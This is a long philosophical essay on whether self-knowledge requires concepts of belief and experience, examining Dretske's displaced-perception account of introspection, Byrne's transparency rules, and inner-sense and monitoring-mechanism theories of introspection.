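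Psychologists who deny that three-year-olds have the concept of belief use "concept" in a more demanding sense. They expect a child who has the concept to understand, for instance, that Smith can be wrong about where the ball is. The argument for the conceptual requirement works only if "concept" means the same thing throughout.

If "concept" has the undemanding sense throughout, the conceptual requirement may be easy to satisfy. Suppose a trainer rewards a rat for pressing one lever when it is hungry and another when it is not. Eventually a structure in the rat's brain responds to hunger, whatever caused the hunger, and controls which lever the rat presses. Dretske's account might then allow that the rat has a simple concept of hunger and knows that it is hungry. One could reply that the structure represents an empty stomach, which is not a mental state, but further training might make it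 respond to hunger rather than to an empty stomach. The conceptual requirement would then be true, but it would not show that self-knowledge requires the kind of understanding adults have.

If "concept" has the demanding sense throughout, frogs and rats probably have no beliefs, and a premise that was almost true by definition now needs an argument. Dretske suggests a position in between when he says that a child's first concept of water may only approximate an adult's and that she may refine it over time. Suzy might likewise have a rough concept of belief that she can use in some cases but not yet in cases of false belief. There might then be no definite answer to whether she knows that she believes the dog is loose, which seems reasonable for a child who is still learning what beliefs are.

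### Can information cause a belief?

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Dretske's summary with commentaries, according to a review of *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1987). In one commentary, Suppes challenges Dretske's claim that nobody would hesitate to say that an attendant who looks at a boiler's pressure gauge knows the pressure. Suppes answers that scientists have long had a theory of measurement error because many errors have no cause that anyone can identify and remove. He thinks the attendant can know at most what the gauge reads, and he doubts even that, because people's expectations affect what they see.

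Applied to the mind, this objection would cast doubt on people's judgements about how things appear to them, as well as their judgements about the outside world. If expectations can distort someone's reading of a gauge, they might also distort her judgement about her own experience.

In another commentary, quoted in Chater's thesis, Haber blames the failure of information theory in psychology on its inability to allow for what the recipient of a signal already knows. Dretske's definition does allow for this, through its clause about background knowledge. Even if that clause does not make the definition circular, his account of knowledge could be circular in other ways.

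One difficulty is explaining how information can cause a belief. Jäger notes that causes are usually thought to be events, whereas information is abstract. He therefore restates the account so that a signal must cause the belief because it carries the information, and must do so through a "non-deviant causal chain". To see why the last condition might be needed, suppose a friend's agreed pattern of knocks sets off a brain disorder whose only effect is to convince the listener that his friend has arrived. The pattern carries the information and causes the belief, but it is doubtful that the listener knows his friend is there. If "non-deviant" just means "of the kind that produces knowledge", however, the account is circular.

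Dretske's treatment of possible mistakes raises a similar worry. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door does not know that it is Jimmy if it could be his twin brother Johnny. Johnny may rarely come home at that hour, but his coming home need only be what Dretske calls a relevant possibility. If we can decide which possibilities are relevant only by asking whether the person would still have knowledge, we need to understand knowledge before we can apply Dretske's definition of it. *Knowledge and the regularity theory of information* (1990) likewise argues that his account is inadequate as a theory of knowledge, and that it seems impossible to tighten without bringing back justification, which he wanted to avoid. *Dretske on knowledge and content* (Gjelsvik, 1991) argues that Dretske's explanation of how information causes belief also leads to cases of epistemic bad luck.

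Jäger's main objection is that the definition of information has a consequence Dretske rejects. If a signal gives a statement a probability of 1, it also gives a probability of 1 to everything the statement entails. So if the sight of Jenny carries the information that she is at the door, it also carries the information that there is a material world, unless that was already certain. Dretske denies that anything could carry this information. Dretske might reply that the existence of a material world is a fixed background condition, with a probability of 1 before anyone sees Jenny. Jäger thinks Dretske cannot give this reply, because Dretske takes scepticism too seriously to give its denial a probability of 1.

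These objections challenge Dretske's explanation of how knowledge differs from a lucky true belief, but they weaken the argument about Suzy much less. A philosopher could replace "caused by information" with "justified" or another condition, and the argument would still work as long as knowledge required belief and belief required concepts.

### Jun's objection

In *Dretske on Introspection and Knowledge*, Jun (2015) argues that Dretske's account of introspection conflicts with his account of knowledge. Jun uses a definition of knowledge from Dretske's paper *Conclusive Reasons*, not the information-based one. On this definition, someone knows that P only if she has a reason for believing it that would not hold unless P were true.

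Dretske designed that definition to exclude cases like one described by the philosopher Edmund Gettier. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a certain job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. He infers that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job and, unknown to him, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because his evidence concerns Jones and would have been the same if his own pocket had been empty.

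According to Dretske's account of introspection, a person learns that she is experiencing blue by being aware of a blue object, such as a chair, not by being aware of her experience. Jun therefore takes the person's reason for believing that she is experiencing blue to be that the chair is blue. This reason is not conclusive, because a blue chair could look red to her. Jun concludes that the person cannot know what colour she is experiencing.

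Jun considers the reply that she has a further reason, which concerns her own mental states. But he argues that to know that this reason held, she would have to rely on another fact about a physical object, which would lead to an infinite regress. Another reply is that she needs no conclusive reason, because her belief is guaranteed to be true. In that case, Jun says, there is knowledge without conclusive reasons, and Dretske's definition is wrong.

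Jun also imagines a woman who lacks the concept of blue and takes all her experiences of blue to be experiences of green. He thinks her belief could not be false, because she represents the chair as green. But this seems to confuse her experience with her judgement about it. On Dretske's view, as Jun himself describes it, evolution fixes how the chair looks to her, while learning fixes how she classifies it. If she means by "green" what other people mean, her belief is false. If she means blue, it is true, and she is just using the wrong word. The case shows that a person can have an experience and a concept of experience, and still apply the wrong colour concept to it.

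Jun's argument about the blue chair overlooks a qualification that he reports. Dretske allows a reason to be an experience, and says that it may make no sense to require the person to know that she has such a reason. Suppose the woman's reason is that the chair looks blue to her, not that it is blue. The chair could not look blue to her unless she were experiencing blue, so her reason is conclusive. She need not know that she has it, so no regress begins. But the chair could also look blue to an animal that had no concept of experience. The animal would have the same conclusive reason, and on Dretske's account it would lack the woman's knowledge only because it could not form the belief that it was experiencing blue.

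## Can we infer what we experience from what we perceive?

Having the concept of experience does not explain how a woman looking at a blue chair comes to know that she is experiencing blue. In his paper *Introspection* (1994) and his book *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995), Dretske argued that she learns about her experience by looking at the chair, not by looking inward.

Dretske thought that introspection is a form of displaced perception, which means learning a fact about one thing by perceiving another. For example, a driver learns that her tank is empty by looking at the fuel gauge, and a man learns that the postman has come by hearing his dog bark. Dretske thought that in introspection we learn a fact about our own mind by perceiving something that is seldom inside us and never mental.

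### How the model works

Barz, in *Introspection as a Game of Make-Believe*, sets out the driver's reasoning as an inference:

1. The needle points to E.
2. The needle would not point to E if the tank were not empty.
3. So the tank is empty.

Dretske calls the second line a connecting belief because it connects what the driver perceives with what she learns. She need not think about it each time. In a passage that Byrne and Paul quote, Dretske requires only that she take the connection for granted "at some level". But a passenger who doesn't know what the gauge measures will learn nothing about the tank from seeing the same needle.

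Introspection would follow the same pattern. Suppose a woman is looking at a red ball:

1. She sees the ball and comes to believe that it is red.
2. She has a connecting belief that links the ball's being red with her experience of it.
3. She concludes that she is seeing the ball as red.

To see a ball as red, in this sense, is to have a visual experience that represents it as red, whether or not it is red.

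Aydede (2002), in *Is Introspection Inferential?*, explains which concepts this inference requires. To believe that the ball is red, the woman needs the concept of red. Aydede says that without it she might still see the ball perfectly well, but she could not find out that she was experiencing red. For the connecting belief and the conclusion, she also needs a concept of seeing or of experience. He thinks this involves some idea of representation, since she has to think of her experience as being about the ball. Skokowski, in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, accordingly describes introspection on this view as metarepresentation. A young child could believe that the ball is red but could not take the further steps, so if the model is right, knowing about one's experiences requires having these concepts.

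Dretske uses a pressure gauge to explain why looking at the ball could be enough. Suppose the gauge is in a state that would mean 10 pounds per square inch if it were working properly, but the pressure in the tank is really 14. An observer who wants to know how the gauge represents the tank has to find out what that state would indicate in a working gauge, and measuring the pressure in the tank won't help her. The gauge, Dretske says, need only "look at the world", because it is already in a state that represents the tank as being at 10. Similarly, the woman doesn't have to examine her experience to discover what it represents, because that is how the ball looks to her. This comparison may explain why she has the information in a way that nobody else does. But the gauge has the same sort of information and knows nothing, so Dretske still needs the connecting belief.

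### How introspection differs from reading a scale

A person does not learn her weight from a bathroom scale if she misreads it, or if she reads it correctly but wrongly believes that it works. According to Cheng's *Privileged Access to Information*, Dretske held that introspection, by contrast, can give knowledge even if the perception is wrong and even if the belief connecting what is perceived to what is experienced is false. He thought this was why introspective knowledge seems so direct.

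The claim about perception is plausible. Suppose a red flower looks yellow to the woman, and she takes it to be yellow. If she concludes that she is experiencing yellow, her conclusion is true despite her mistake about the flower, because the experience that caused the mistake is an experience of yellow.

Byrne and Paul nevertheless ask what Dretske's argument for this claim is, because many philosophers have concluded from Gettier's cases that reasoning from a falsehood, as Smith did about the ten coins, cannot give anyone knowledge. Dretske could answer that Smith was right only by coincidence, whereas when a flower looks yellow to a woman, it is no coincidence that she is right that she is experiencing yellow.

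It is harder to see how the connecting belief could be false. Barz assumes that it has to be true. If the needle is stuck at E, the driver doesn't know that her tank is empty, even if it happens to be. Dretske could say that introspection is different because its conclusions are true anyway. But if they would be true whether or not the connecting belief was, that belief doesn't explain why introspection is reliable, and it is unclear why the model includes it.

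Cheng's own objection is that people seem to just know what they experience, without inferring it. This is weaker evidence against the model than it may appear, because Dretske never required the inference to be conscious. An experienced driver, for example, doesn't notice that she is using the gauge to infer how much fuel is left.

### Aydede's dilemma

Byrne and Paul set their students the exercise of saying what the connecting beliefs are and how anyone knows them. Aydede tries to answer the first part and finds only two candidates:

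- If the ball is red, I am now seeing it as red.
- If I believe the ball to be red, then I am seeing it as red.

The conditional about the ball's colour is often false, as everyone knows. A red ball in a closed cupboard is still red, even though no one can see it. The woman could restrict the conditional to cases where she has learned the ball's colour by sight, but then she would already need to know that she was seeing it, which is what she is trying to find out.

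The conditional about her belief is often false too, because somebody may have told her over the telephone that the ball is red. To apply it, she also has to know that she believes the ball is red, not just that it is red, so the inference assumes self-knowledge of belief. If she gets this knowledge by another inference, she seems to need another connecting belief, such as "if the ball is red, I believe that it is", which is also often false. If she gets it without inference, Aydede sees little point in insisting that she must infer what she experiences, though he admits that the two claims are consistent.

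Aydede finds a possible repair in some of Dretske's remarks, though he doubts that Dretske accepted it. The connecting belief might be that if I have come to believe *without inference* that the ball is red, I am seeing it as red. This would exclude the telephone call, provided that believing what one is told counts as inference. A person could learn by watching others that colours go with sight and sounds with hearing, and then apply this theory to herself, much as she might learn that all human beings have kidneys and infer that she has them.

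Aydede thinks the repair makes matters worse, since the woman now has to know how she formed her belief as well as what it is. It also fails for properties that more than one sense can detect. She can come to believe without inference that the ball is round either by looking at it or by holding it. If she knows only that she believes this and did not infer it, she can't tell whether she is seeing the shape or feeling it, yet people can almost always tell. Dretske told Aydede that he thinks no property is available to two senses, which Aydede considers a major concession.

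Pain poses a different problem for this model. If pain represents damage to the body, someone with a pain in his side would first have to believe that, say, his liver was damaged, and then infer that he was in pain. But people often know they are in pain without believing anything about damage. With an itch, any inference goes in the opposite direction, from the itch to the conclusion that something is irritating the skin. And most people have no idea what an itch represents, except perhaps some disturbance in that place. They could say the same about a tickle, so the concept of a disturbance would not help them tell the two apart.

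A defender of Dretske might reply that "pain" primarily refers to the bodily condition, so noticing the condition is noticing the pain. Aydede answers that if this were so, someone who took a painkiller and felt nothing would still be in pain as long as his leg was injured. This seems right, at least about the ordinary meaning of the word. Barz restricts his own account to visual experience, partly because he doubts that pains and itches are about anything in the outside world.

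Finally, the repaired model leaves the woman without privileged access to her own experience. Anyone who knew that she had just come to believe, without inference, that the ball was red would be as able as she was to work out what she was experiencing, so having the experience would give her no advantage. Aydede concludes that introspecting an experience does not essentially involve inference. He and Güzeldere offer a rival account based on inner information.

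### Kemmerling's objection

Kemmerling, in *Selbstkenntnis als ein Test für den naturalistischen Repräsentationalismus*, reaches a similar result by asking what the perceiver relies on as a sign. The dog's barking is a reliable sign that the postman has come. Harvey looks at a blue shirt and comes to know that he is seeing it as blue. Kemmerling considers three possibilities for what corresponds to the barking in Harvey's case.

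One possible sign that Harvey sees the shirt as blue is the blueness of the shirt, which is what his experience represents. But a reliable sign has to depend on what it is a sign of, and the shirt's colour does not depend on whether Harvey sees it. Another is his visual experience, but in the dog example that corresponds to the man's hearing the dog, not to the barking. It is also too close to what it is supposed to indicate. Saying that Harvey's experience of seeing the shirt as blue is a sign that he sees it as blue is like saying that the state he is in when he has a cold is a sign that he has a cold. The last possibility is the fact that Harvey has the experience, which Kemmerling thinks is the same suggestion in other words.

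Harvey can't come to know that he sees the shirt as blue by inferring it from the premise that the shirt looks blue to him. When Cheng explains the model, the connecting belief is that the flower would not look red to me unless I had an experience of that kind. This is true, but for the shirt to look blue to Harvey just is for him to see it as blue, so if he starts from that premise, he already has the knowledge that the inference was meant to provide. The premise that the shirt *is* blue doesn't have this defect, but it gives him no reason to think that he is seeing anything.

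Skokowski words the connecting belief differently, as the belief that experiences of a property are generally reliable indicators of that property. This belief is reasonable, but it supports an inference from Harvey's experience to the colour of the shirt, and Harvey needs to infer his experience from the colour.

Dretske accepted the objection. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, he thanks Kemmerling for showing him that he did not know he was conscious in the way he had thought he did. He went on to doubt that anything a person is aware of indicates that she is aware of it.

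### Can the model do without a connecting belief?

In a May 2000 letter to Barz, Dretske still describes introspection as displaced, but says that "there is no connecting belief". On his account, children first know *what* they experience, such as blue. As they grow up, they learn to put "it seems to me" in front of it, and their knowledge of what they experience becomes knowledge *that* they experience it. Cheng finds the same change in Dretske's work from 1999 on, which holds that when a person is aware of a flower's redness, the colour itself reveals to her what kind of experience she is having.

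Cheng objects that this version cannot explain why adults gain the knowledge and young children don't. A child and an adult can look at the same red flower and be equally aware of its colour, but only the adult becomes aware that she is having an experience of red. Cheng thinks the obvious explanation is that the adult has the concepts of a red flower and of an experience, and a belief about how the two are related. But this is the connecting belief that Dretske had given up. Dretske must either take it back and treat introspection as an inference, or leave the difference between the adult and the child unexplained.

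The argument shows that the adult must have something the child lacks, but not that it must be a connecting belief. It could be the concept of experience and the habit of applying it in the right circumstances. Dretske suggests this in his letter when he says that children *learn* to add the words. Cheng's own solution is similar. It borrows the expressivist idea that a child who at first reaches for ice cream, and later says "Ice cream!", eventually learns to say "I want ice cream". She has to acquire the concept of wanting and some connecting beliefs along the way, but once she has mastered the practice, she can speak directly from her desire without consciously thinking of any connecting belief.

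Barz raises a more serious difficulty, that the version without a connecting belief does not explain what justifies people in adding "it seems to me". They cannot add it to just any belief about their surroundings. Suppose a woman looks at a white wall in blue light and knows that the wall is white. If she added "it seems to me" to her belief, she would conclude that she had an experience of a white wall, but the wall looks blue to her.

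Barz therefore suggests that she first pretend that conditions for seeing are perfect, much as children in a sandpit pretend that a pile of sand is a cake. Within the pretence, there is a blue wall in front of her. She can then put "I have the visual experience that" in front of that statement and get the right answer. Barz thinks a connecting belief with a different content can justify this step. The proposal handles the blue light well, but it requires more of her than Dretske's model, because she must understand the difference between good and bad conditions for seeing before she can pretend they are good.

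### Byrne's rule for belief

Gareth Evans remarked in 1982 that if someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider the same things I would if they had asked whether there will be one. I think about armies and treaties, not about my own mind. Philosophers call belief transparent in this sense, because we look through it to the world.

Alex Byrne turns the remark into a rule, which Gertler quotes in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*:

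If p, believe that you believe that p.

Here "p" stands for any statement, such as "the dog is loose". Byrne (2012), in *Knowing What I See*, says that someone follows a rule of this kind only if she forms the belief because she recognizes that the condition holds. With most rules, she can still end up with a false belief. For example, a birdwatcher who follows the rule "if a bird has a red head, believe that it is a woodpecker" will be wrong about a red-crested cardinal. But anyone who follows the rule for belief ends up with a true belief. To follow it, Suzy's mother has to recognize that the dog is loose. If she recognizes this, she believes it, so her further belief that she believes it is true. Byrne calls such rules self-verifying.

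If the dog is in fact asleep in the kitchen, the mother is, strictly speaking, only trying to follow the rule, because nobody can recognize what is not so. But she still believes that the dog is loose, so she is right that she believes it. Dretske claimed this advantage for introspection when he said that the perception need not be true.

Byrne avoids Aydede's dilemma by distinguishing a rule from a premise. The mother can follow the rule without believing the statement "if the dog is loose, I believe that it is", which is often false because dogs get out without anyone noticing. Similarly, someone can follow the rule of taking an umbrella when it rains without believing that she has one whenever it rains. The mother passes directly from believing that the dog is loose to believing that she believes it.

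She can do this only if she has the concept of belief, because following the rule means forming a belief about a belief. Suzy can recognize that the dog is loose, but without that concept she can't form the belief that she believes that it is loose. Byrne's account therefore gives a simple answer to Cheng's question about the adult and the child. It does not show that *all* self-knowledge requires such concepts, since it covers only self-knowledge that consists in having a belief.

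The rule also doesn't cover beliefs that a person lacks. Byrne points out that he can easily tell that he doesn't know whether there is a hawk nearby, but he can't discover his ignorance by asking himself whether there is one.

### Is it a bad inference?

Someone who reasons "the dog is loose, so I believe that the dog is loose" seems to be reasoning badly, because the fact that the dog is loose is hardly evidence of what anyone believes. Byrne calls this the evidential objection and takes it from Dretske's essay on zombies.

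Byrne's reply uses a related rule, "if p, believe that you know that p", which is also self-verifying. Conclusions based on inadequate evidence are usually false, and when they are true it is usually by accident, so they are not knowledge. But conclusions that people reach by following a self-verifying rule are always true, and not by accident. Byrne admits that this is not sufficient for knowledge, and asks why we should think that anything is missing.

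In a note to the same essay, Dretske denies that a reliable belief is knowledge if the believer has no grounds for it. Suppose a man dreams that his blood contains iron and believes it from then on. If nobody could live without iron in his blood, the man's belief can't be false while he is alive, but he still doesn't know it. A 2015 handout from MIT's graduate seminar *Perception* quotes the note and raises the question of whether Byrne's solution is consistent with it.

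The dreamer would believe that his blood contained iron no matter what else was true of him, whereas the mother's conclusion depends on what she believes. If she had thought that the dog was in the kitchen, she would have concluded that she believed it was there. Her belief that the dog is loose also carries the information that she has it, if only trivially, and it causes her to believe that she has it. So she seems to satisfy Dretske's information-based definition of knowledge. Dretske could insist that her grounds must be something she is aware of, and she need not be aware of her belief before she draws the conclusion. But that requirement goes beyond his definition.

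Gertler raises a further doubt, arguing that the method of transparency does not explain privileged access. One reason to think so is that considering a question can change a person's mind. If someone asks the mother whether the gate is safe, and she thinks about it for the first time and decides that it isn't, she can learn what she believes now by following the rule, but not what she believed before she was asked.

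### Extending the rule to seeing

Evans's remark was about belief, and Conlan, Merlo and Wright (2020) note in *Eyes Directed Outward* that he never offered it as the key to self-knowledge in general. Byrne extends the approach to intentions in Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, and in a 2018 book he also defends a version of it for perception, sensation, desire, emotion, memory, imagination and thought. Each kind of mental state needs its own rule. For example, "If p, believe that you hope that p" would fail because people often hope for what is not so.

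For seeing, the obvious rule is "if there is a hawk over there, believe that you see a hawk". This rule is not self-verifying, because a birdwatcher can know that there is a hawk on the fence post from hearing it or from being told by a friend. Adding to the rule that the hawk must be right in front of her doesn't help, because her friend could tell her that too. The difficulty resembles Aydede's problem about shape, since information that something is so does not normally show which sense it came from.

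The birdwatcher could also take into account that her eyes are open and facing the hawk. Byrne replies by imagining that a medical condition has made her eyelids transparent. She closes her eyes, knows they are closed, and still sees the hawk. If someone asked her whether she saw it, she would say yes without hesitation, so she was not relying on evidence about her eyelids.

According to the MIT handout, Byrne's solution is to restrict the rule to the kind of information that vision provides about a thing's shape, orientation, depth, colour, shading, texture and movement. If the birdwatcher has such information about something, and it is a hawk, she should believe that she sees a hawk. This would also help with the ball, because sight presents its roundness along with its colour and shading, while touch presents its roundness without them. As with belief, nobody can follow the rule without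 the concept used in its conclusion, which here is the concept of seeing.

The handout questions whether the restriction is enough. Someone who remembers a hawk vividly, or reads a detailed description of a view, may have the same kind of information without seeing the hawk or the view. Byrne could say that remembered information is poorer than what vision supplies. But if the birdwatcher can tell from the richness of her information that it comes from vision, she has evidence that she is seeing, and she no longer learns this just by attending to the hawk. If she can't tell, she could seemingly apply the rule to memories and descriptions too, and conclude that she sees what she only remembers or has read about.

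## Can an inner mechanism produce self-knowledge without inference?

The birdwatcher could easily tell seeing from remembering if she could look at her own mind. John Locke thought that people can do something like this, and said the capacity might be called an internal sense. Aydede and Güzeldere trace the idea from Locke through Kant to two recent philosophers, David Armstrong and William Lycan. If people have an inner sense, a woman looking at a blue chair needs neither a connecting belief nor a rule like Byrne's to find out what she is experiencing, because a mechanism in her brain detects the experience much as her eyes detect the chair.

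### Scanning one's own mind

Armstrong described introspection as one part of the brain scanning another. The detected state causes the scanner's report, but the two are separate states, so the scanner may miss a belief or report one that isn't there. In this respect it resembles the thermometer's second dial rather than its original pointer. Armstrong's truck driver is an example of perception without scanning. He must have seen the bends, since he steered round them, but nothing in him was monitoring what he saw.

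In Lycan's version, quoted in teaching notes from the University of Hong Kong, consciousness is the working of internal attention mechanisms, whose function is to relay or coordinate information about what is going on in the mind. If no such mechanism is directed at a pain, the person has the pain but it is not conscious.

Some philosophers think that a conscious state is one that its owner perceives inwardly, while others think that it is one she has a thought about (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*). The difference matters for the conceptual requirement because nobody can think that she is in pain without the concept of pain, but perhaps she could perceive her pain without it. In *Consciousness Neglect and Inner Sense* (2001), Siewert objects that Lycan relies on nonconceptual higher-order representation without explaining the notion well enough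 to show that we are entitled to apply it to ourselves. Even if Lycan could explain it, inner perception without concepts would make a person aware of her pain, but not aware that she was in pain.

Dretske wants an account of introspection on which it has nothing to do with looking inward, which Lycan jokingly calls "counter-etymological". Dretske's objection to inner sense starts from ordinary perception. He finds out that there is beer in the fridge by seeing a bottle and recognizing it from the way it looks. If he can't see the bottle, he may have to rely on a photograph or a witness, but he always learns the fact by being aware of some object and its properties. If introspection worked this way, he would have to be aware of his experience and of some property by which he could recognize it as an experience. He says that he has experiences of beer bottles "but not experiences of beer bottle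 experiences", just as he can see himself step on an ant but can't see himself see one.

Lycan accepts much of this. According to Dretske, Lycan holds that inner sense doesn't represent experiences as having properties, because experiences lack the "ecologically significant features" that things like beer bottles have. Dretske thinks this leaves "inner sense" as a label for an unexplained way of knowing. He adds in a note that Lycan offers the theory as an account of what makes experiences conscious, not really as an account of how people know that they have conscious experiences.

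The objection works better against the comparison with sight than against the idea of an inner mechanism. A woman with her eyes shut usually knows whether her knee is bent, even if she can't name any feature by which she can tell. Receptors in her muscles and joints help produce this belief, and few people would deny that it is knowledge. Dretske could reply that she is at least aware of the bend, since he allows that someone can learn that it is getting cold by feeling the cold. But then Lycan could say that introspection makes her aware of her experience in the same minimal way. Dretske denies this, relying on his own case and Shoemaker's criticisms of inner perception, which he considers definitive.

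### The monitoring mechanism

In *Reading One's Own Mind*, Nichols and Stich propose a mechanism that doesn't have to recognize a belief by its properties. They assume that the mind stores representations of what a person believes in one way, which they call the Belief Box, and representations of what she wants in another, which they call the Desire Box. Being in the Belief Box just means having the causes and effects typical of beliefs, not being in a particular place in the brain. For instance, perception can produce a representation in the Belief Box, and the person can use it as a premise in reasoning.

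When Suzy's mother believes that the dog is loose, the mechanism works as follows:

1. It takes as input the representation in her Belief Box with the content that the dog is loose.
2. It copies this representation and inserts the copy into the blank in "I believe that ___".
3. It puts the result, "I believe that the dog is loose", back into the Belief Box, so that she now believes this too.

Nichols and Stich say that such a mechanism would be trivial to build and would do much the same for desires, intentions and imaginings. In their later book *Mindreading*, quoted in notes on MIT OpenCourseWare (2015), they allow that a distinct but parallel mechanism might handle these other states.

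The mechanism takes the mother directly from believing that the dog is loose to believing that she believes it, without inference from any premise about dogs, gates or herself. Someone following Byrne's rule makes the same transition, but Byrne considers it a kind of reasoning that starts from a fact about the world. This is why he needs a separate rule for each kind of mental state, and why he has so much trouble explaining how we know that we see something. Nichols and Stich's mechanism takes its input from the mind, and it can distinguish desires from beliefs by the box each representation came from.

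Unlike Byrne's rule, the mechanism can produce false beliefs. If a fault made it copy a representation from the mother's Desire Box into the blank in "I believe that ___", she might think she believes the dog is safely home when she only wants it to be. The mechanism also can't run all the time. It puts its output back into the Belief Box, so if it copied everything there, it would soon fill the box with beliefs about beliefs about beliefs. Nichols and Stich avoid this by saying it works only when something activates it.

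### Copying a content and supplying an attitude

Copying simply explains why the mother is right about what she believes, since her representation of the dog as loose recurs unchanged in the new belief. But the mechanism can't copy "I believe that" from her original belief, because that belief is about the dog, not about herself or believing. The mechanism has to add these words, and it is not clear what gives them their meaning.

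An inner mechanism could be like an office copier that stamps INVOICE on everything from its left-hand tray and ORDER on everything from its right-hand tray. If people use the trays properly, the stamps are always correct. But the copier has no concept of an invoice, and the stamp means "invoice" only because of how people in the office use it.

Nichols and Stich discuss a similar worry. They distinguish detecting a mental state, such as noticing that someone wants ice cream, from reasoning about it, such as predicting that she will go to the corner shop. Their monitoring mechanism only detects mental states, and only one's own. To reason about anyone's mental states, including their own, people need a theory of mind, a body of information about how mental states work. They think the monitoring mechanism is innate and starts working early in childhood, well before the theory of mind is complete.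 During this time a child can do very little with the mechanism's output. For example, she can't reason that if she believed a certain action would get her what she wants, she would probably want to do it.

Some philosophers would say that a word with so few connections to other thoughts does not yet mean "believe". Nichols and Stich don't argue the point, because they have no theory of what gives concepts their content, and one of them suspects that looking for such a theory is misguided. They say these philosophers can suppose that the mechanism at first produces thoughts of the form "I *bel* that p", and that "*bel*" comes to mean "believe" as the child's theory of mind develops.

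Suzy may therefore already have a state that we could write as "I bel that the dog is loose", where "bel" responds selectively to her beliefs. On Dretske's account that may be enough for an undemanding concept of belief, in which case Suzy would know that she believes the dog is loose. But if having the concept means understanding that beliefs can be false, the mechanism can't supply it, and Suzy would have a reliable label for her beliefs before she understood what the label meant.

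Nichols and Stich are much less confident about experiences. A person looking into a quarry can come to believe that there are rocks below, but also that she sees rocks, or that a toy rock looks like a real one. They suggest that a separate set of mechanisms monitors perception. They also suspect that there is more to an experience than what it represents. If so, these mechanisms can't just copy an experience into the blank in "I see that ___". Nichols and Stich admit that they have no idea how to describe the mechanisms further.

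### Why RED carries two pieces of information

In their more detailed proposal about experience, Aydede and Güzeldere divide the mind into sensory systems, which deliver information about the body and its surroundings, and a central conceptual system, which uses this information to control voluntary behaviour. When a woman sees a ripe tomato, her experience may represent its exact shade, which they call red16. She can't recognize that exact shade later from memory, and may be able to classify it only as dark red. Her concept RED (they write concepts in capitals) therefore loses some information, but very little compared with a concept such as ROBIN. To classify something as a robin, she has to abstract from its size, distance and orientation, and from the way light falls on its feathers.

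Colour and shape differ in another way. If she sees a square, she also sees its sides and corners and can attend to them separately. But suppose a surface is red because it reflects certain wavelengths of light in certain proportions. Her experience carries information about these proportions, since the surface could not be red without them, but she cannot work them out from the experience. Aydede and Güzeldere compare this to a buzzer that sounds only when a camera connected to it detects one particular scene. The buzz carries all the information that a picture of the scene would, but nobody can extract the details from it. They use the term "sensory concepts" for concepts like RED, which lie close to experience and concern qualities that appear simple.

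Robins can affect the senses in indefinitely many ways. A person may recognize a robin by sight or by its song, or learn about robins from a book, so ROBIN does not depend on any particular kind of experience. Aydede and Güzeldere think that RED does. When someone applies RED to something she sees, she always does so because she has an experience of red, and they think that only a limited range of brain states can realise that experience. They write the information carried by RED as an ordered pair:

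information carried by RED = ⟨redness, experience of red⟩

The concept carries information about the tomato's surface *by* carrying information about the experience. Dretske's doorbell example works in the same way.

This causes a problem for Dretske's theory. In his book he held that a concept represents whatever it carries the most specific information about, provided that it does not carry that information by way of something nearer. By that test, RED represents an experience, not a colour. Appealing to functions doesn't help, because the function of RED can be described as indicating either red surfaces or experiences of red, which usually occur when red surfaces do. Aydede and Güzeldere answer that the conceptual system has to put together a coherent picture of the surroundings. A woman uses colour, along with shape and texture, to recognize a tomato as an object in front of her. If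 TOMATO applied to the object but RED applied to her experience, it would be hard to understand what she was thinking when she thought of a red tomato.

### Pain and red

Pain has the same structure. Aydede and Güzeldere assume for simplicity that it represents damage to the body:

information carried by PAIN = ⟨tissue damage, experience of damage⟩

But unlike RED, which applies to surfaces, PAIN applies to the experience. Someone who says that her foot hurts, and then learns that nothing is wrong with it, need not withdraw her claim to be in pain. Aydede and Güzeldere suggest two reasons for the difference. The other senses usually provide little information about the inside of the body, so the conceptual system has less need to combine information from pain with a picture of external objects. Also, the experience hurts whether or not there is any damage, so the experience is what demands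 attention. They find some support in the way people occasionally speak of pain as if it were a bodily condition. Someone may say, for instance, that her headache lasted all through an argument, although she did not feel it for most of that time.

If the concept PAIN applies to an experience, then recognizing that one is in pain already counts as introspection. It requires having that concept and being able to tell pain from, say, an itch or a feeling of warmth, but not the idea that pain represents anything. Aydede and Güzeldere conclude that young children can think and talk about their pains before they understand what beliefs and other representations are. This account avoids the difficulty that pain raises for the view that introspection is displaced perception.

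To introspect an experience of red, a person has to use the concept RED in a new way. When a woman looks at a tomato and judges that it is red, her concept RED already carries information about her experience. When she introspects, she uses the same structure to think about the experience itself. Aydede and Güzeldere call this a phenomenal concept, and say that her thought is roughly "This is how redness is registered", where "this" picks out the experience. They think this explains why people who try to examine an experience of red seem to find only the redness of the tomato, since the only concept those people have for describing the experience is the one they use for the colour.

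According to Aydede and Güzeldere, she can make this switch only if she has at least a rudimentary concept of registering or representing something. They think children learn to make it between the ages of three and four, as they acquire such concepts. They compare this to learning about wine. A beginner who learns what experts mean by certain words may start to notice qualities she missed before, though the same information was reaching her all along. They also connect the switch with the clause about background knowledge in Dretske's definition of information. Once a child knows that people have experiences, this becomes part of her background knowledge about the source, and she can learn more from the same signal.

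### Does the information supply the concept?

Aydede and Güzeldere's account keeps the conceptual requirement but makes it easier to meet. A child who has learned to recognize red things already uses a structure that carries information about her experience of red, so she does not have to invent a concept of that experience from nothing. She needs even less for pain. If the account is right, Suzy could know she is in pain but be unable to know she is having an experience of red, because PAIN, unlike RED, applies to experiences from the start.

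Much of this depends on facts about the brain. If indefinitely many brain states could realise the same person's experiences of red, RED would resemble ROBIN, and would carry information about the colour but not about any particular kind of brain state. Aydede and Güzeldere think the evidence supports them, but say they are ready to be corrected. They explain why it would be useful for RED to apply to surfaces and PAIN to experiences, but leave psychologists and neuroscientists to discover how the mind does this. They also leave open exactly how learning about representation lets a child switch from one use of RED to the other.

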